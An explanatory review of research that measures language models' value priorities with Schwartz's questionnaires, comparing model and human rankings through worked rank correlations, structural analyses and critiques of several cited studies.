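Schwartz and Bardi read each group's ratings both on their own and against the average across groups. On their own, the Singapore teachers' ratings suggest that they care most about safety and the people close to them, with some concern for strangers and some room for independent thinking. Compared with the average, their concern for people close to them is ordinary, they give strikingly little weight to independent thinking, and they value security, conformity and tradition unusually highly. Tradition ranks only seventh in Singapore, but it usually ranks even lower.

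American students rank benevolence, or devotion to friends and family, first, but so do people almost everywhere, and the Americans rate it only slightly above average. They are unusual in how much they value achievement and pleasure and how little they value universalism. They also rate power higher than students elsewhere do, but this doesn't show in their ranking because power still comes last. Cultures may often differ in this way. *Lessons Without Borders?* (2026), which compares story morals written by people and by models, cites earlier research in which cultures share the general order but differ in how strongly they endorse less popular values such as power.

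Schwartz and Bardi compare this to reading a personality test. A man who scores 99 for neuroticism and 105 for conscientiousness seems more conscientious than neurotic. But most people score lower on neuroticism than on conscientiousness, and compared with those norms he is high in neuroticism and low in conscientiousness.

In personality psychology, *How are personality trait and profile agreement related?* distinguishes normativeness, how closely a person's profile resembles the average one, from distinctiveness, how far the person is above or below average on each trait. A correlation with the pan-cultural hierarchy measures normativeness, so it gives almost no information about what is distinctive in a group's or a model's values.

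Comparing ratings with the norm has a weakness too, since it means comparing average ratings across nations, which Schwartz and Cieciuch advise against. It also does not replace a group's own order. Singapore teachers rate self-direction well below the norm and tradition well above it, but they still rate self-direction higher than tradition (3.97 against 3.58), and that order will guide a teacher who has to choose between the two.

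### One model, value by value

The same arithmetic works for a model. *Do LLMs Have Consistent Values?* (Rozen, Bezalel and colleagues, 2024) reports several models' average PVQ-RR scores for each of the 19 refined values. One set comes from GPT-4, an OpenAI model from 2023, answering as many different people, each holding one named value, with random variation set to a minimum. GPT-4 is old, but the published averages let anyone check the calculation. The human ranks come from the medians of Schwartz and Cieciuch's 49 groups.

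| Refined value | Human rank | GPT-4 average | GPT-4 rank | Squared rank difference | GPT-4 average minus human median |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Benevolence: caring | 1 | 1.18 | 2 | 1 | +0.39 |
| Benevolence: dependability | 2 | 0.92 | 5 | 9 | +0.19 |
| Self-direction: action | 3 | 0.59 | 7 | 16 | −0.01 |
| Self-direction: thought | 4 | 0.70 | 6 | 4 | +0.12 |
| Universalism: concern | 5 | 1.12 | 3 | 4 | +0.62 |
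| Universalism: tolerance | 6 | 1.26 | 1 | 25 | +0.89 |
| Security: societal | 7 | 0.41 | 8 | 1 | +0.09 |
| Security: personal | 8 | 0.21 | 9 | 1 | −0.07 |
| Hedonism | 9 | −0.31 | 14 | 25 | −0.54 |
| Achievement | 10 | 0.07 | 11 | 1 | −0.01 |
| Face | 11 | −0.28 | 13 | 4 | −0.33 |
| Universalism: nature | 12 | 0.98 | 4 | 64 | +1.09 |
| Stimulation | 13 | −0.48 | 16 | 9 | −0.37 |
| Conformity: interpersonal | 14 | −0.41 | 15 | 1 | −0.25 |
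| Humility | 15 | 0.20 | 10 | 25 | +0.41 |
| Conformity: rules | 16 | −0.21 | 12 | 16 | +0.05 |
| Tradition | 17 | −0.98 | 17 | 0 | −0.26 |
| Power: resources | 18 | −1.91 | 18 | 0 | −0.58 |
| Power: dominance | 19 | −2.14 | 19 | 0 | −0.74 |

The table ranks GPT-4's values by their averages. Rozen and colleagues give both benevolence (caring) and universalism (concern) rank 3, but caring's average of 1.18 puts it second. Correcting this does not change ρ at two decimal places.

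The squared differences add up to 206. With 19 values, n(n² − 1) is 6,840, so ρ = 1 − 6 × 206/6,840 = 0.82.

Protecting nature, which GPT-4 puts fourth and people put twelfth, accounts for almost a third of the disagreement. Leaving it out and reranking the other 18 values raises ρ to 0.88. Much of the agreement comes from the bottom of the list, where GPT-4 and people put tradition and the two power values in the same places. Without those three, the sum of squared rank differences is still 206, but n(n² − 1) drops to 4,080 and ρ falls to 0.70. GPT-4 therefore follows the human order of the other 16 values more loosely than 0.82 suggests. The lower figure doesn't replace 0.82, because placing power last is real agreement with people.

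Combining the 19 values into the original ten changes the figure again. GPT-4's order is then universalism, benevolence, self-direction, security, achievement, hedonism and conformity (tied), stimulation, tradition and power. This order has a ρ of 0.89 with the newer human medians, combined in the same way, and 0.96 with the 13 general samples of 2001. The two figures differ mainly because universalism ranks fourth in the newer data and joint second in the older. A single set of answers can therefore yield 0.70, 0.82, 0.89 or 0.96, depending on the values counted and the human data used.

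### Yardsticks for a high figure

Studies often compare a correlation with what chance would produce. If two orders are unrelated, ρ averages zero with a standard deviation of 1/√(n − 1), which is 0.33 for ten values and 0.24 for 19. Every correlation in the previous paragraph is far above these figures.

Chance is an easy standard to beat, though. If someone knows only that benevolence comes first, tradition ninth and power tenth, as in the student samples, and puts the other seven values in random order, the ρ between their ranking and the human order will average 0.66. The same problem arises in research on first impressions. *Is what is beautiful good and still more accurately understood?* explains that people can seem to judge a stranger accurately when they are only relying on what most people are like.

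The average profile also tends to be flattering. People admire benevolence and distrust the pursuit of power, so a model that simply gave admirable answers would come close to the human order. Wood and Furr (2015), in *The Correlates of Similarity Estimates are Often Misleadingly Positive*, call this problem the normative-desirability confound, and it affects indices of overall similarity in general.

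Human samples provide a better comparison. The median ρ between a nation and the average of the other nations was 0.91 for the general samples, 0.88 for teachers and 0.82 for students. A model with a ρ of 0.8 on the ten values therefore agrees with the average about as well as a typical student sample, and less well than a typical sample of teachers or the general public. A ρ of 0.96 would put it closer to the average than most nations are. This is possible because individual nations can differ from the average, while a model trained on text from many countries might blend their value rankings.

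Schwartz and Bardi provide a second benchmark, which shows how much the choice of items affects the order. Using answers from 49 samples in 43 nations, they randomly split the items for each value between two shorter questionnaires and compared the two resulting orders. Across 20 such splits, the average ρ was 0.84, with a range from 0.75 to 0.91. In three quarters of the splits, benevolence, conformity, hedonism, tradition, stimulation and power stayed within one place of their average rank, and the other four values stayed within two.

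So two sets of questions about the same ten values, answered by the same people, can produce orders that correlate only 0.84. This matters most for studies that give a model different questions from the ones people answered, or that infer values from its writing. In such a study, a ρ of about 0.84 might fall short of 1 only because the questions differ. It matters less when the model and the people answer the same questionnaire, since both orders depend on the same items. For full questionnaires, 0.84 may be too low, because the Israeli students' averages on two very different questionnaires correlated 0.95.

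These benchmarks all use ten values and don't transfer directly to a list of 19. Moving one value from last place to first lowers ρ from 1 to 0.45 with ten values, but only to 0.70 with 19. The longer list also gives some values more weight, since it splits universalism into three values but keeps tradition as one. Its narrower values lie closer together, so their order is less certain. The human medians for protecting nature and for stimulation differ by only 0.005, so a tiny change would swap their places.

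### Numbers to report beside the correlation

A study should print the model's average for each value next to the human one, because a rank correlation doesn't show the size of the differences. GPT-4 rates protecting nature more than a point above the human median on a scale from 1 to 6. For at least 14 of the 19 values, its average lies outside the range that covers the middle half of the 49 human groups. A typical human group would be outside that range for about half the values. Differences in how groups use the questionnaire could explain small gaps, but probably not a gap of a whole point.

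GPT-4's answers are also more extreme overall. Its averages range from −2.14 to 1.26, a spread of 3.4 points, while the human medians span 2.2. The Pearson correlation, about 0.91 here, doesn't reflect this difference either, because doubling all of GPT-4's scores would leave it unchanged.

A model can also correlate highly with the human order without distinguishing among the values people rank highest. When Rozen and colleagues had GPT-4 answer under a series of different names instead, its averages for the top six human values were all 0.66. It scored caring for friends, thinking independently and tolerating strangers the same, yet its ρ with the human order was about 0.90. *Whose Values?* (2025), which measures the values people see in social media posts, describes an extreme case of tied scores. Two posts that express none of the 19 values agree perfectly, but the correlation between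 them is undefined because all their scores are tied.

Simulated respondents can match the human order fairly well and still get the levels wrong. In *Can LLM-Simulated Respondents Pre-Test Survey Questions?* (2026), ranking 22 survey questions by average answer gave a fairly similar order for simulated and real respondents (ρ = 0.71). But the simulated respondents reported walking a few times a week, while the real ones reported walking a few times in the past month. One remedy is to also report a measure that depends on the size of the scores. *Personalized Alignment of Language Models with Human Value Profiles* (2026) adds the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which treats each profile as a set of shares that sum to one and measures how far apart the two sets are.

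A study that simulates many people should also report how much their answers vary, because the average can be right even if every simulated person gives the same answers, which no human population does. *Plausible but Not Valid* (2026) tested models on questionnaires about work and found that, for the median model, the standard deviation of answers to an item was about half the human one (0.55 times on one questionnaire and 0.47 times on another). Its results are not about values, but the same check would be easy to do with the PVQ-RR. The study should also check the correlations between answers. *On the Credibility of Evaluating LLMs using Survey Questions* (2026) found that some models' average answers to the World Values Survey, an international survey of beliefs and attitudes, were close to people's, but the correlations between their answers followed different patterns.

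Researchers should say which human data they use and why, because GPT-4's ten-value order agrees noticeably better with the 2001 averages than with the newer medians. If the model is meant for users in one country, that country's own order may be a better standard. A model that copied the average order would misplace self-direction for Singapore teachers and universalism for American students.

Whatever standard they choose, researchers can calculate the same correlation for each human sample and report where the model ranks among them. In the 2001 data, a model with a Pearson correlation of 0.79 would rank behind 102 of the 123 national samples.

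## Questionnaires answered by models as themselves

The simplest comparison gives a model the value questionnaire without assigning it a role. The way the model then answers is called its default persona. *Assessing the Alignment of Large Language Models With Human Values* (Hadar-Shoval, Asraf and colleagues, 2024) measured the default personas of four chatbots in August 2023: Google's Bard, Anthropic's Claude 2, and OpenAI's GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. All four are now outdated, but later studies have the same design problems.

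Each model answered all 57 items of the PVQ-RR ten times, each time in a new browser tab. Hadar-Shoval and colleagues centred the scores and compared them with the medians of Schwartz and Cieciuch's 49 groups.

Human respondents rate how much the person in each portrait is like them. Hadar-Shoval and colleagues instead told the models that their creators had designed them to have a certain personality style, and asked how well each statement matched the style the creators wanted. They chose this wording to make the models answer as if they had values, because a model has none of its own to report.

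But a model could answer that question by guessing what a technology company would want its chatbot to be like, and the guess would probably be flattering. An employee can describe the company's ideal employee without resembling that person. Hadar-Shoval and colleagues tried a second version of the prompt, with small changes to the words and sentence structure, and got very similar scores. This is good evidence that small changes of wording didn't matter, but it doesn't show how the models would have answered the question that people get.

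### Higher or lower than people

All four models rated universalism higher than the human median, and achievement, face and power lower. All but GPT-3.5 also rated self-direction higher. The models rated security lower too, except for GPT-3.5's rating of societal security. Some models rated benevolence and conformity higher than people do, and others rated them lower.

Hadar-Shoval and colleagues describe this as a substantial divergence from human values. Models could still rank values much as people do, because a profile can differ from the human one on several values and keep almost the same order. The table starts from the human medians, combined into the original ten values, then raises universalism by half a point and lowers achievement and power by half a point each. These shifts are invented, but they go in the direction that all four models showed, and each moves its value outside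 the range of the middle half of human groups.

| Basic value | Human median | Rank | After the shifts | New rank |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Benevolence | 0.76 | 1 | 0.76 | 1 |
| Self-direction | 0.59 | 2 | 0.59 | 3 |
| Security | 0.30 | 3 | 0.30 | 4 |
| Universalism | 0.25 | 4 | 0.75 | 2 |
| Hedonism | 0.23 | 5 | 0.23 | 5 |
| Achievement | 0.08 | 6 | −0.42 | 8 |
| Stimulation | −0.11 | 7 | −0.11 | 6 |
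| Conformity | −0.21 | 8 | −0.21 | 7 |
| Tradition | −0.72 | 9 | −0.72 | 9 |
| Power | −1.37 | 10 | −1.87 | 10 |

The squared rank differences add up to 12, so ρ is 1 − 12/165 = 0.93. People already rank power last, so a model that rates it far lower than they do doesn't reduce the rank correlation. Universalism is already in the upper half, so a higher rating moves it up only a little. Most of the differences Hadar-Shoval and colleagues found exaggerate the human order rather than overturn it. They did not calculate a rank correlation themselves, so it is still unknown how close each model came to the human order.

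Hadar-Shoval and colleagues' test of the differences also makes it hard to judge how large the gaps were. They used a one-sample t-test, which divides the gap between a model's average and the human median by the uncertainty of the model's average over its ten runs. If a model gives nearly the same answers every time, that uncertainty is very small, so even a tiny gap produces a large t. For example, if a model scores 0.60 on concern for justice, where the human median is 0.50, and its runs have a standard deviation of 0.1, t is about 3.2, well above the 2.53 they required for significance. Yet a quarter of the human groups score 0.67 or higher, so a score of 0.60 would not be unusual for a human group. The article's heatmap shows these t-values, so a deep colour can mean either a large gap or a very consistent model.

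### Did the answers form the circle?

Hadar-Shoval and colleagues also conclude that the models' answers reproduced the human value structure. They correlated the ten values across all 40 runs and listed the strong correlations they considered similar to Schwartz's model, including one of −0.55 between benevolence and conformity.

According to the theory, however, these two values are compatible. Both concern getting along with the people one deals with, and Schwartz's usual diagram puts conformity and tradition together in one wedge beside benevolence. The negative correlations between conformity and security (−0.46) and between self-direction and stimulation (−0.47) fit the theory just as poorly, because the values in each pair are direct neighbours. Achievement and benevolence, which should conflict, correlate at +0.26.

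A few odd pairs don't necessarily invalidate the overall pattern, so it helps to average the correlations by distance on the circle. The same group repeated the questionnaire in November 2023, with the same four models and 20 runs each, for a study of family medicine, *Embedded values-like shape ethical reasoning of large language models* (2024). The averages below come from the two published correlation tables.

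| Places apart on the circle | Pairs | Mean correlation, August | Mean correlation, November |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (neighbours) | 10 | 0.12 | 0.09 |
| 2 | 10 | −0.09 | −0.08 |
| 3 | 10 | −0.13 | −0.12 |
| 4 | 10 | −0.10 | −0.15 |
| 5 (opposites) | 5 | −0.35 | −0.24 |

The correlations show a faint trace of the circle. In both rounds, neighbouring values correlate more positively than opposite ones. In between, the correlations hardly change with distance and are close to −0.11, which centring alone would produce among ten unrelated values.

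Even this trace is hard to interpret, because 40 runs of four models can't be treated as 40 separate respondents. Hadar-Shoval and colleagues used linear discriminant analysis, which finds the combination of values that best separates the models. Along that combination, about 92% of the variation in August was between models and 8% was between runs of the same model. The correlations therefore mostly reflect how four averages line up. With four unrelated pairs of numbers, a correlation has a standard deviation of 0.58 around zero, so figures like −0.55 and −0.46 could easily arise by chance. Neither the negative nor the positive correlations are therefore good evidence for or against the circle.

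Some of these correlations were unstable when the study was repeated. Conformity and tradition correlated at 0.62 in August, which the first article cites as evidence for the human structure, but at 0.05 in November. The correlations between benevolence and conformity (−0.54) and between conformity and security (−0.44) stayed negative. These two may reflect a lasting difference between the four products, but four is a small sample.

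Hadar-Shoval and colleagues also support their case with a confirmatory factor analysis, which tests whether the items meant to measure a value vary together as if they had a common source. They analyzed each value separately, so the results can't show how the values relate to one another. The August results were also weaker than the article's conclusion suggests. The analysis for benevolence failed to produce a solution, and three values had too few items to test. Of the remaining six, only conformity, security, tradition and self-direction met all the criteria the researchers had set.

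### Do the ratings predict choices?

A model's answers to a questionnaire would matter more if they predicted what the model does elsewhere. Hadar-Shoval and colleagues wrote two dilemmas from mental health care, one setting universalism against power and the other setting self-direction against tradition. Each model answered each dilemma ten times and always chose universalism and self-direction, so all 80 answers agreed with the questionnaire scores.

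This evidence is weaker than it seems because the four models always chose alike, so the dilemmas can't show that a model with a higher universalism score is more likely to choose universalism. People generally rank universalism far above power and self-direction far above tradition, so a person with ordinary priorities would probably have made the same choices. Because no people answered the dilemmas, it is unclear whether the models' unusual ratings affected their choices.

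In the family medicine study, the models answered four dilemmas ten times each, and this time not all of the answers agreed. Two dilemmas, about flu vaccines and experimental treatment abroad, set equal access to care against status and personal connections. The other two, about dialysis at the end of life and contraception, set the patient's own wishes against the norms of the community.

In November, GPT-3.5 rated power and tradition higher than people do and self-direction lower, unlike the other three models. Its high rating for power matched its choices in the flu vaccine dilemma, where it chose the power option nine times out of ten, while GPT-4 and Claude 2 always chose universalism and Bard did so nine times. But the four models chose universalism in 38 of 40 answers about treatment abroad, and in the remaining two dilemmas every model always chose self-direction, including GPT-3.5,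 despite its low rating for that value. A match in one of four dilemmas is little evidence of a link between a model's ratings and its choices.

GPT-3.5 rated both power and universalism above the human median, which does not mean it rated power above universalism. A choice between the two values should depend on how the model itself ranks them, and a comparison with the median does not show that.

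In August, GPT-3.5 rated power, the value people rank last, lower than people do. Three months later the result had reversed, although the two articles give the same version date for the OpenAI models. Whatever the reason, this inconsistency makes the default persona an unreliable basis for predictions.

### Questions that do not fit a program

Segerer (2025), in *Cultural Value Alignment in Large Language Models*, gave Google's Gemini 2.0, OpenAI's ChatGPT-4o and DeepSeek R1 an older, 40-item version of the Portrait Values Questionnaire. Segerer kept the standard question of how much the person described in each item is like you. Based on the contrast between collectivist and individualist cultures, Segerer expected DeepSeek, which comes from a Chinese company, to rate caring for others higher and personal success lower than the other two models.

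The analysis groups the items into the theory's four broad categories, with hedonism under openness to change. It uses ordinal regression to estimate how the odds of a higher rating differ by category and model. Those odds were about 3.5 times as high for self-transcendence items as for openness items, with a plausible range of 2 to 7. Conservation items were rated no higher or lower than openness items. Self-enhancement items were probably rated lower, though that estimate was less certain.

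Segerer gives no human figures, but the 2001 averages allow a rough comparison. Averaging the ten values within each category across the 13 general samples gives 4.57 for self-transcendence, 3.81 for conservation, 3.74 for openness to change and 3.10 for self-enhancement. People thus show the same pattern as the models, including the near tie between conservation and openness to change. The agreement is coarse because four categories are too few to show, for example, whether a model rates tradition below security, as people do.

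DeepSeek differed from the other two on self-enhancement, as Segerer had predicted, but not on self-transcendence. Its odds of a higher rating on self-enhancement items were about an eighth of what its general level would suggest, but this estimate is very imprecise, with a plausible range from one two-hundredth to nine tenths. Segerer doesn't state how many times each model answered. Because the study included only one Chinese model, its results also can't separate the influence of Chinese text from that of anything else DeepSeek's developers did differently.

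The models' written explanations of their ratings suggest another reason. DeepSeek rated an item about impressing others low because, it wrote, "I don't have personal goals, ambitions, or the desire to impress others". Gemini described itself in much the same way but gave a different rating, "a little like me", reasoning that developers and users judge its performance, which is a kind of success. Segerer therefore suggests that DeepSeek was avoiding the role of someone who seeks power rather than rejecting power as a value.

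This problem is not limited to DeepSeek. A person who answers "not like me" to an item about wealth means that wealth matters little to them, but a model may give the same answer because a program can't own anything. Items about helping others, however, fit an assistant well because its purpose is to help people. Hadar-Shoval and colleagues' prompt partly avoids this problem, since a company can want its chatbot to have a style whether or not the chatbot has ambitions. Centring does not correct the misfit, because the misfit affects some values and not others. So a model could reproduce the top and bottom of the human order because the items at the top describe an assistant and those at the bottom describe a human being with a career.

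### Models that cannot chat

Language models built before chatbots could not fill in a questionnaire by writing numbers on request. In *AI Psychometrics*, Pellert, Lechner and colleagues (2024) gave the PVQ-RR to six of these models by using their ability to estimate whether one sentence follows from another. For every portrait, the researchers recorded the probability that the model gave to each possible answer, from "not like me at all" to "very much like me".

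Their results look little like the human order. Most of the models scored low on most values, possibly because they tended to use the lower end of the scale, which centring would correct. But two of the six hardly distinguished the ten values. Another, DistilRoBERTa, scored low on everything except hedonism, stimulation and, to some extent, benevolence. DeBERTa scored high on achievement, and noticeably higher when the portraits described a man.

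The comparison with the chatbots isn't clean, because these models are older and smaller, and Pellert and colleagues collected the models' answers differently. It still rules out the idea that any model trained on a large amount of human text will rank values in the human order when given the questionnaire.

### A hundred models and 95,000 people

In September 2026, Zhang, Chen and colleagues published a much larger comparison, *Do LLMs Have Values?*, which uses the World Values Survey instead of Schwartz's questionnaires. They gave 106 models 242 questions from the survey, which about 95,000 people had answered between 2017 and 2022. They had five language models label each question with whichever of Schwartz's ten values it concerns, and kept the labels that most of the five agreed on. They converted every answer to a score between 0 and 1. A person's score for a value is the average over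 the questions with that label.

For the models, the study used the probabilities of the possible answers instead of a single answer, and paired each question with 625 backgrounds. Each background combined four kinds of pressure (economic hardship, social norms, risk to the community and social hierarchy), each set at one of five levels. The results therefore partly reflect how models respond to imposed situations, not only their default persona.

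A cluster analysis sorted the human respondents into five types, from the "Curious Idealist" (37.1% of people) to the "Dynamic Challenger" (10.5%), which scores high on stimulation, power and self-direction. Zhang and colleagues report that leading models most resemble the Dynamic Challenger, the rarest type, and are far from the human average. The average distance was 0.527 between people and 0.984 between the closed commercial models and the human average. Gemini 2.5 Pro was furthest from the human average at 1.505, while Claude Opus 4.6 (0.608) and Claude Sonnet 4.6 (0.643) were much closer. Zhang and colleagues conclude that models have a narrow, idealised set of values unlike any human group's.

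The measure's results for people give reason to doubt that conclusion, which would be important if the measure worked. The average respondent's three highest values on this measure are universalism, power and conformity, in that order, but power comes last on average in the human data from Schwartz's own questionnaires. So the measure's "power" score probably measures something other than what Schwartz means by power.

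One label shows how this could happen. The survey asks how important friends are in people's lives, and all five models labeled this question as stimulation and conformity. In Schwartz's theory it would fall under benevolence, the concern for people close to oneself. Zhang and colleagues treat unanimous labels as a sign of high confidence, but five models trained on similar text can make the same mistake.

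Another problem is that the scores are uncentred averages of raw answers, so somebody who agrees with most things scores high on most values. This probably explains why one of the five types, the "Quiet Conformist" (24.4% of people), scores low on all ten. For the same reason, a model that gives high ratings throughout will seem far from the average person even if it orders the values the same way.

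The results for the models are also less uniform than the summary suggests. Of the 12 commercial models in the published table, nine are closest to the "Dynamic Challenger", and six of those nine come from OpenAI. Only one of the ten models with freely available weights is closest to it. Zhang and colleagues also find that many models' answers vary less than those of any national population. This is plausible, but a model's answers vary across situations, while a nation's vary across people, so the two aren't directly comparable.

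### Wording and irrelevant context

All these studies assume that a model has a default persona to measure. Kovač, Sawayama and colleagues (2023), in *Large Language Models as Superpositions of Cultural Perspectives*, challenged that assumption. They gave the questionnaire to the March 2023 version of GPT-3.5 and varied details irrelevant to the questions. In one experiment, they put a short conversation about chess, history, a poem, grammar or a joke before each question. In another, they put the opening of a Wikipedia article about a kind of music, such as jazz or gospel, there instead. In a third, they changed only the format of the question, for example by writing it as Python or C++ code.

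Kovač and colleagues also presented each item separately, so the model's earlier answers couldn't influence later ones, and shuffled the order of the answer options 50 times. Even so, the conversations and the formats significantly shifted all ten values, and the music paragraphs shifted every value except power.

With 50 repetitions, even small shifts can be statistically significant, but some of these shifts were large. Kovač and colleagues report that the model's values often changed much more than people's do, even over eight years of early adulthood. The order of the values matters more here than their levels. The order might have changed, since putting the questions into C++ code instead of a chat lowered benevolence, universalism and self-direction, the three values at the top of the 2001 order.

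Kovač and colleagues conclude that a language model isn't like an individual with stable values. In their view it can take many perspectives, and every prompt brings one out, even a prompt that assigns no role. If they are right, "the model as itself" means only the perspective that a plain questionnaire brings out. A milder reading seems more reasonable. People mostly use chatbots in ordinary conversation, so the answers a model gives there are worth knowing even if C++ code in the prompt would change them. But a study that uses one prompt has measured the model's values only under that prompt, and supporting a broader claim would take several quite different prompts. Rozen and colleagues included a prompt without a role among several, which at least allows such a comparison.

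Later models may be steadier on some values than on others. In Zhang and colleagues' study, the four kinds of pressure in the backgrounds changed power, stimulation and hedonism most, and universalism and benevolence hardly at all. Asking the models to reason step by step changed the average scores only slightly, by 0.056 for hedonism and 0.047 for achievement on a scale from 0 to 1. The doubts about the study's value labels apply to these results too. Still, if the top of a model's order is the steadiest part, studies with different prompts should rank universalism similarly and differ on the middle of the order, which is roughly what Hadar-Shoval and colleagues and Segerer found.

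### Security and conformity

The studies' results differ most clearly on security and conformity. The models that Hadar-Shoval and colleagues tested mostly rated security lower than people do and differed from one another on conformity. The models that Segerer tested rated the conservation items about as high as the openness items. Zhang and colleagues found conformity among the top three values for both Claude models.

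Part of this disagreement arises because the studies made different comparisons. Hadar-Shoval and colleagues compared each model with people, while Segerer compared categories within the models. A model can rate security below the human median and still rank it above stimulation and hedonism, as people do. Zhang and colleagues also ranked values within each model, and conformity ranked high in the Claude models. But conformity was also in the top three for their average human respondent, so its high rank may come from the questions that the survey labels as conformity.

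The rest may depend on which part of a value the questions measure. Conformity covers both obeying rules and not upsetting others, and the GPT-4 scores from Rozen and colleagues were close to the human median for obeying rules but below it for not upsetting others. Segerer's broad category also combines conformity with tradition and security, so a model that valued public safety highly and religious custom little would score in the middle.

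## Questionnaires answered by simulated populations

The answers a model gives as itself vary too little to reveal a value structure, so researchers create a simulated population by running one model many times and telling it to answer as a different person each time. They can then examine priorities and structure separately, as psychologists do with samples of people.

Rozen and colleagues did this with six models. Two were commercial, OpenAI's GPT-4 and Google's Gemini Pro. The other four, whose weights are freely available, were Meta's Llama 3.1 with 8 and 70 billion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts) and Google's Gemma 2 with 9 and 27 billion. Newer models have replaced all six, so the scores are weak evidence about current products, but the design still separates the two questions.

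Each run presented all 57 items of the PVQ-RR in one prompt, so the model answered them in a single session, like a person filling in a form. The prompts came in five kinds:

| Kind of prompt | What it adds to the questionnaire |
|---|---|
| Plain | Nothing |
| Value anchor | An instruction to answer as a person who holds one value, such as "obeying all rules and laws" |
| Demographic | A random age, gender, occupation and hobby |
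| Generated persona | A description of a person, two or three sentences long, that the model wrote beforehand |
| Name | A title and a surname, drawn from five ethnic groups |

For each kind of prompt, the researchers collected 300 completed questionnaires per model, half with portraits of men and half with portraits of women. They did this once at a temperature of 0 and once at 0.7. Temperature controls how random a model's choice of words is. At 0, a model gives nearly the same answer each time it gets the same prompt.

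The anchors come from a different questionnaire about the same 19 refined values, so they express each value without repeating the portraits. A twentieth anchor concerns animal welfare. The labels of the two power anchors seem to be swapped in the published list, where "dominance" is paired with money and possessions and "resources" with authority over others. The two values are adjacent on the circle, so this probably made little difference.

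### The order of the averages

To compare priorities, Rozen and colleagues centred the scores, averaged them over the runs and ranked the 19 values. The rank correlation with the human order was above 0.8 for many combinations of model and prompt. Benevolence usually came near the top and power at the bottom.

GPT-4 with the plain prompt was the clear exception, with a very low correlation. This is surprising because GPT-4 had distinguished the values well when Hadar-Shoval and colleagues asked it which personality style its creators wanted. Rozen and colleagues report that the plain prompt tended to produce either almost no variation between runs or contradictory answers to items that measure the same value. Contradictory answers would make the averages unreliable, since each value has only three items.

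They conclude that the human order appeared consistently across prompts. The published averages mostly support this, but when Gemini Pro answered under different names, ρ fell from 0.84 at temperature 0 to 0.49 at temperature 0.7, because caring for close others dropped from 3rd place to 13th and humility rose from 9th to 2nd. With value anchors, Gemini Pro's order was the same at both temperatures (ρ = 0.79).

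### Turning correlations into a map

To compare structure, the researchers calculated the correlation between every pair of the 19 values across the 300 runs. They then mapped the values in two dimensions by multidimensional scaling, as researchers do with human data. The more positively two values correlate, the closer together they should appear on the map. Two dimensions cannot reproduce all 171 correlations exactly, so the program looks for the arrangement that fits them best.

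The orientation of the finished map is arbitrary. One program might put benevolence on the left and another on the right, although the distances between the points are the same. Procrustes fitting removes such differences by sliding and turning one map until its points lie as close as possible to the matching points on the other. The usual version also resizes the maps. The misfit is the sum of the squared distances that remain between matching points.

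A misfit of 0 means that the maps coincide. When the procedure scales both maps to the same size, the misfit can't exceed 1, and n points scattered at random have an average misfit of about 1 − 1.5/(n − 1). For 19 values, that is 0.92. The scores that Rozen and colleagues report appear to be on this scale. These are the ones for temperature 0:

| Model | Plain | Name | Demographic | Generated persona | Value anchor |
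|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 0.92 | 0.32 | 0.53 | 0.25 | 0.23 |
| Gemini Pro | 0.87 | 0.71 | 0.42 | 0.39 | 0.11 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.80 | 0.60 | 0.47 | 0.58 | 0.18 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 0.61 | 0.45 | 0.29 | 0.37 | 0.10 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 0.42 | 0.23 | 0.19 | 0.39 | 0.10 |
| Gemma 2 27B | none | 0.23 | none | 0.31 | 0.16 |

GPT-4's misfit of 0.92 with the plain prompt is no better than random points would achieve. At temperature 0, the only planned difference between those runs is whether the portraits describe men or women, so there is hardly anything for the correlations to reflect. Some values in Gemma 2 27B's plain answers did not vary at all, so it has no score there. (Its demographic answers were unusable for another reason, because the model did not return scores that the researchers could read.)

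A higher temperature adds variation, but not necessarily the kind found among people. With the plain prompt, GPT-4's misfit was still 0.88 at a temperature of 0.7, and Gemma 2 9B's rose from 0.42 to 0.82. If chance raises one rating and lowers another, the ratings don't vary together as they do between a person who loves adventure and a person who fears it.

### A human order without a human circle

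Value anchors gave the lowest misfit for every model at temperature 0, but they did not always give the order closest to the human one. Gemini Pro's ρ with the human order was slightly higher with names (0.84) than with anchors (0.79), but its misfit was 0.71 with names and 0.11 with anchors. Llama 3.1 70B's ρ was about the same with names (0.81) and anchors (0.83), but its misfit was 0.45 with names and 0.10 with anchors.

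A simulated population can rank values much as people do even when the relations between its values differ greatly from the human ones. This is probably because a title and surname do little to change a model's answers about values. The model's general tendencies show up in the averages, but the simulated people differ too little, or too haphazardly, for the values to form a circle. Names can work nearly as well as anchors, though, as with Gemma 2 9B at temperature 0.7, where the misfit was 0.12 for names and 0.11 for anchors.

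Anchors kept their advantage when Rozen and colleagues repeated the test on the two Llama models, giving them the items one at a time instead of all at once. With anchors, the misfit stayed at 0.18 for the smaller model at temperature 0 and rose from 0.10 to 0.14 for the larger one. With the other prompts, the misfit rose in some cases and fell in others. For the larger model at temperature 0.7, it rose from 0.44 to 0.69 with names and fell from 0.40 to 0.20 with generated personas.

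### What an anchor does to the other values

To find out why an anchor that names only one value improves the relations between all 19, the researchers arranged the values in their order around the circle and looked at how each value's score varied with its distance from the anchored value. The anchored value scored highest, its neighbours nearly as high, and the values on the far side of the circle lowest. The averaged scores followed a curve close to a sine wave for every model except Gemma 2 9B.

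A wave of this kind is enough to produce the circle. Suppose that a value's score in a given run is

score = m + b × cos(d)

where d is the angle on the circle between that value and the anchor, b is the strength of the anchor's effect, and m is the value's general level, which does not depend on the anchor. If the researcher uses anchors from all around the circle equally often, the cosine averages out to zero and the value's average score is simply m. The correlation between two values is then the cosine of the angle between them. With 19 evenly spaced values, neighbours are 19 degrees apart and correlate at 0.95, while values on opposite sides correlate at about −0.99. Real answers are noisier, so the correlations are weaker, but the pattern is the same.

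This simple model also explains how a simulated population can rank values in the human order without reproducing the circle. The order of the averages depends only on m, which evenly spread anchors don't change, while the circle depends on b. A population with names can have a human-like m and hardly any b. When an anchored population ranks power last, the low rank has to come from the model's tendency to rate power low across roles, because the prompts ask for people who love power about as often as for people who love kindness.

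### A structure of its own, or knowledge of people?

Rozen and colleagues stress that the prompt mentions only one value. If the model only followed that instruction, the other 18 scores would not change and the circle of values would not appear. So those scores must reflect something the model learned about which values go together.

It is less clear that the model itself has values organised in this way. A novelist could fill in the questionnaire for twenty characters, one devoted to tradition, another to adventure. The answers would probably arrange the values in a good circle. They would show that the novelist understands people but reveal almost nothing about the novelist's own values. By contrast, nobody tells human respondents which value to put first.

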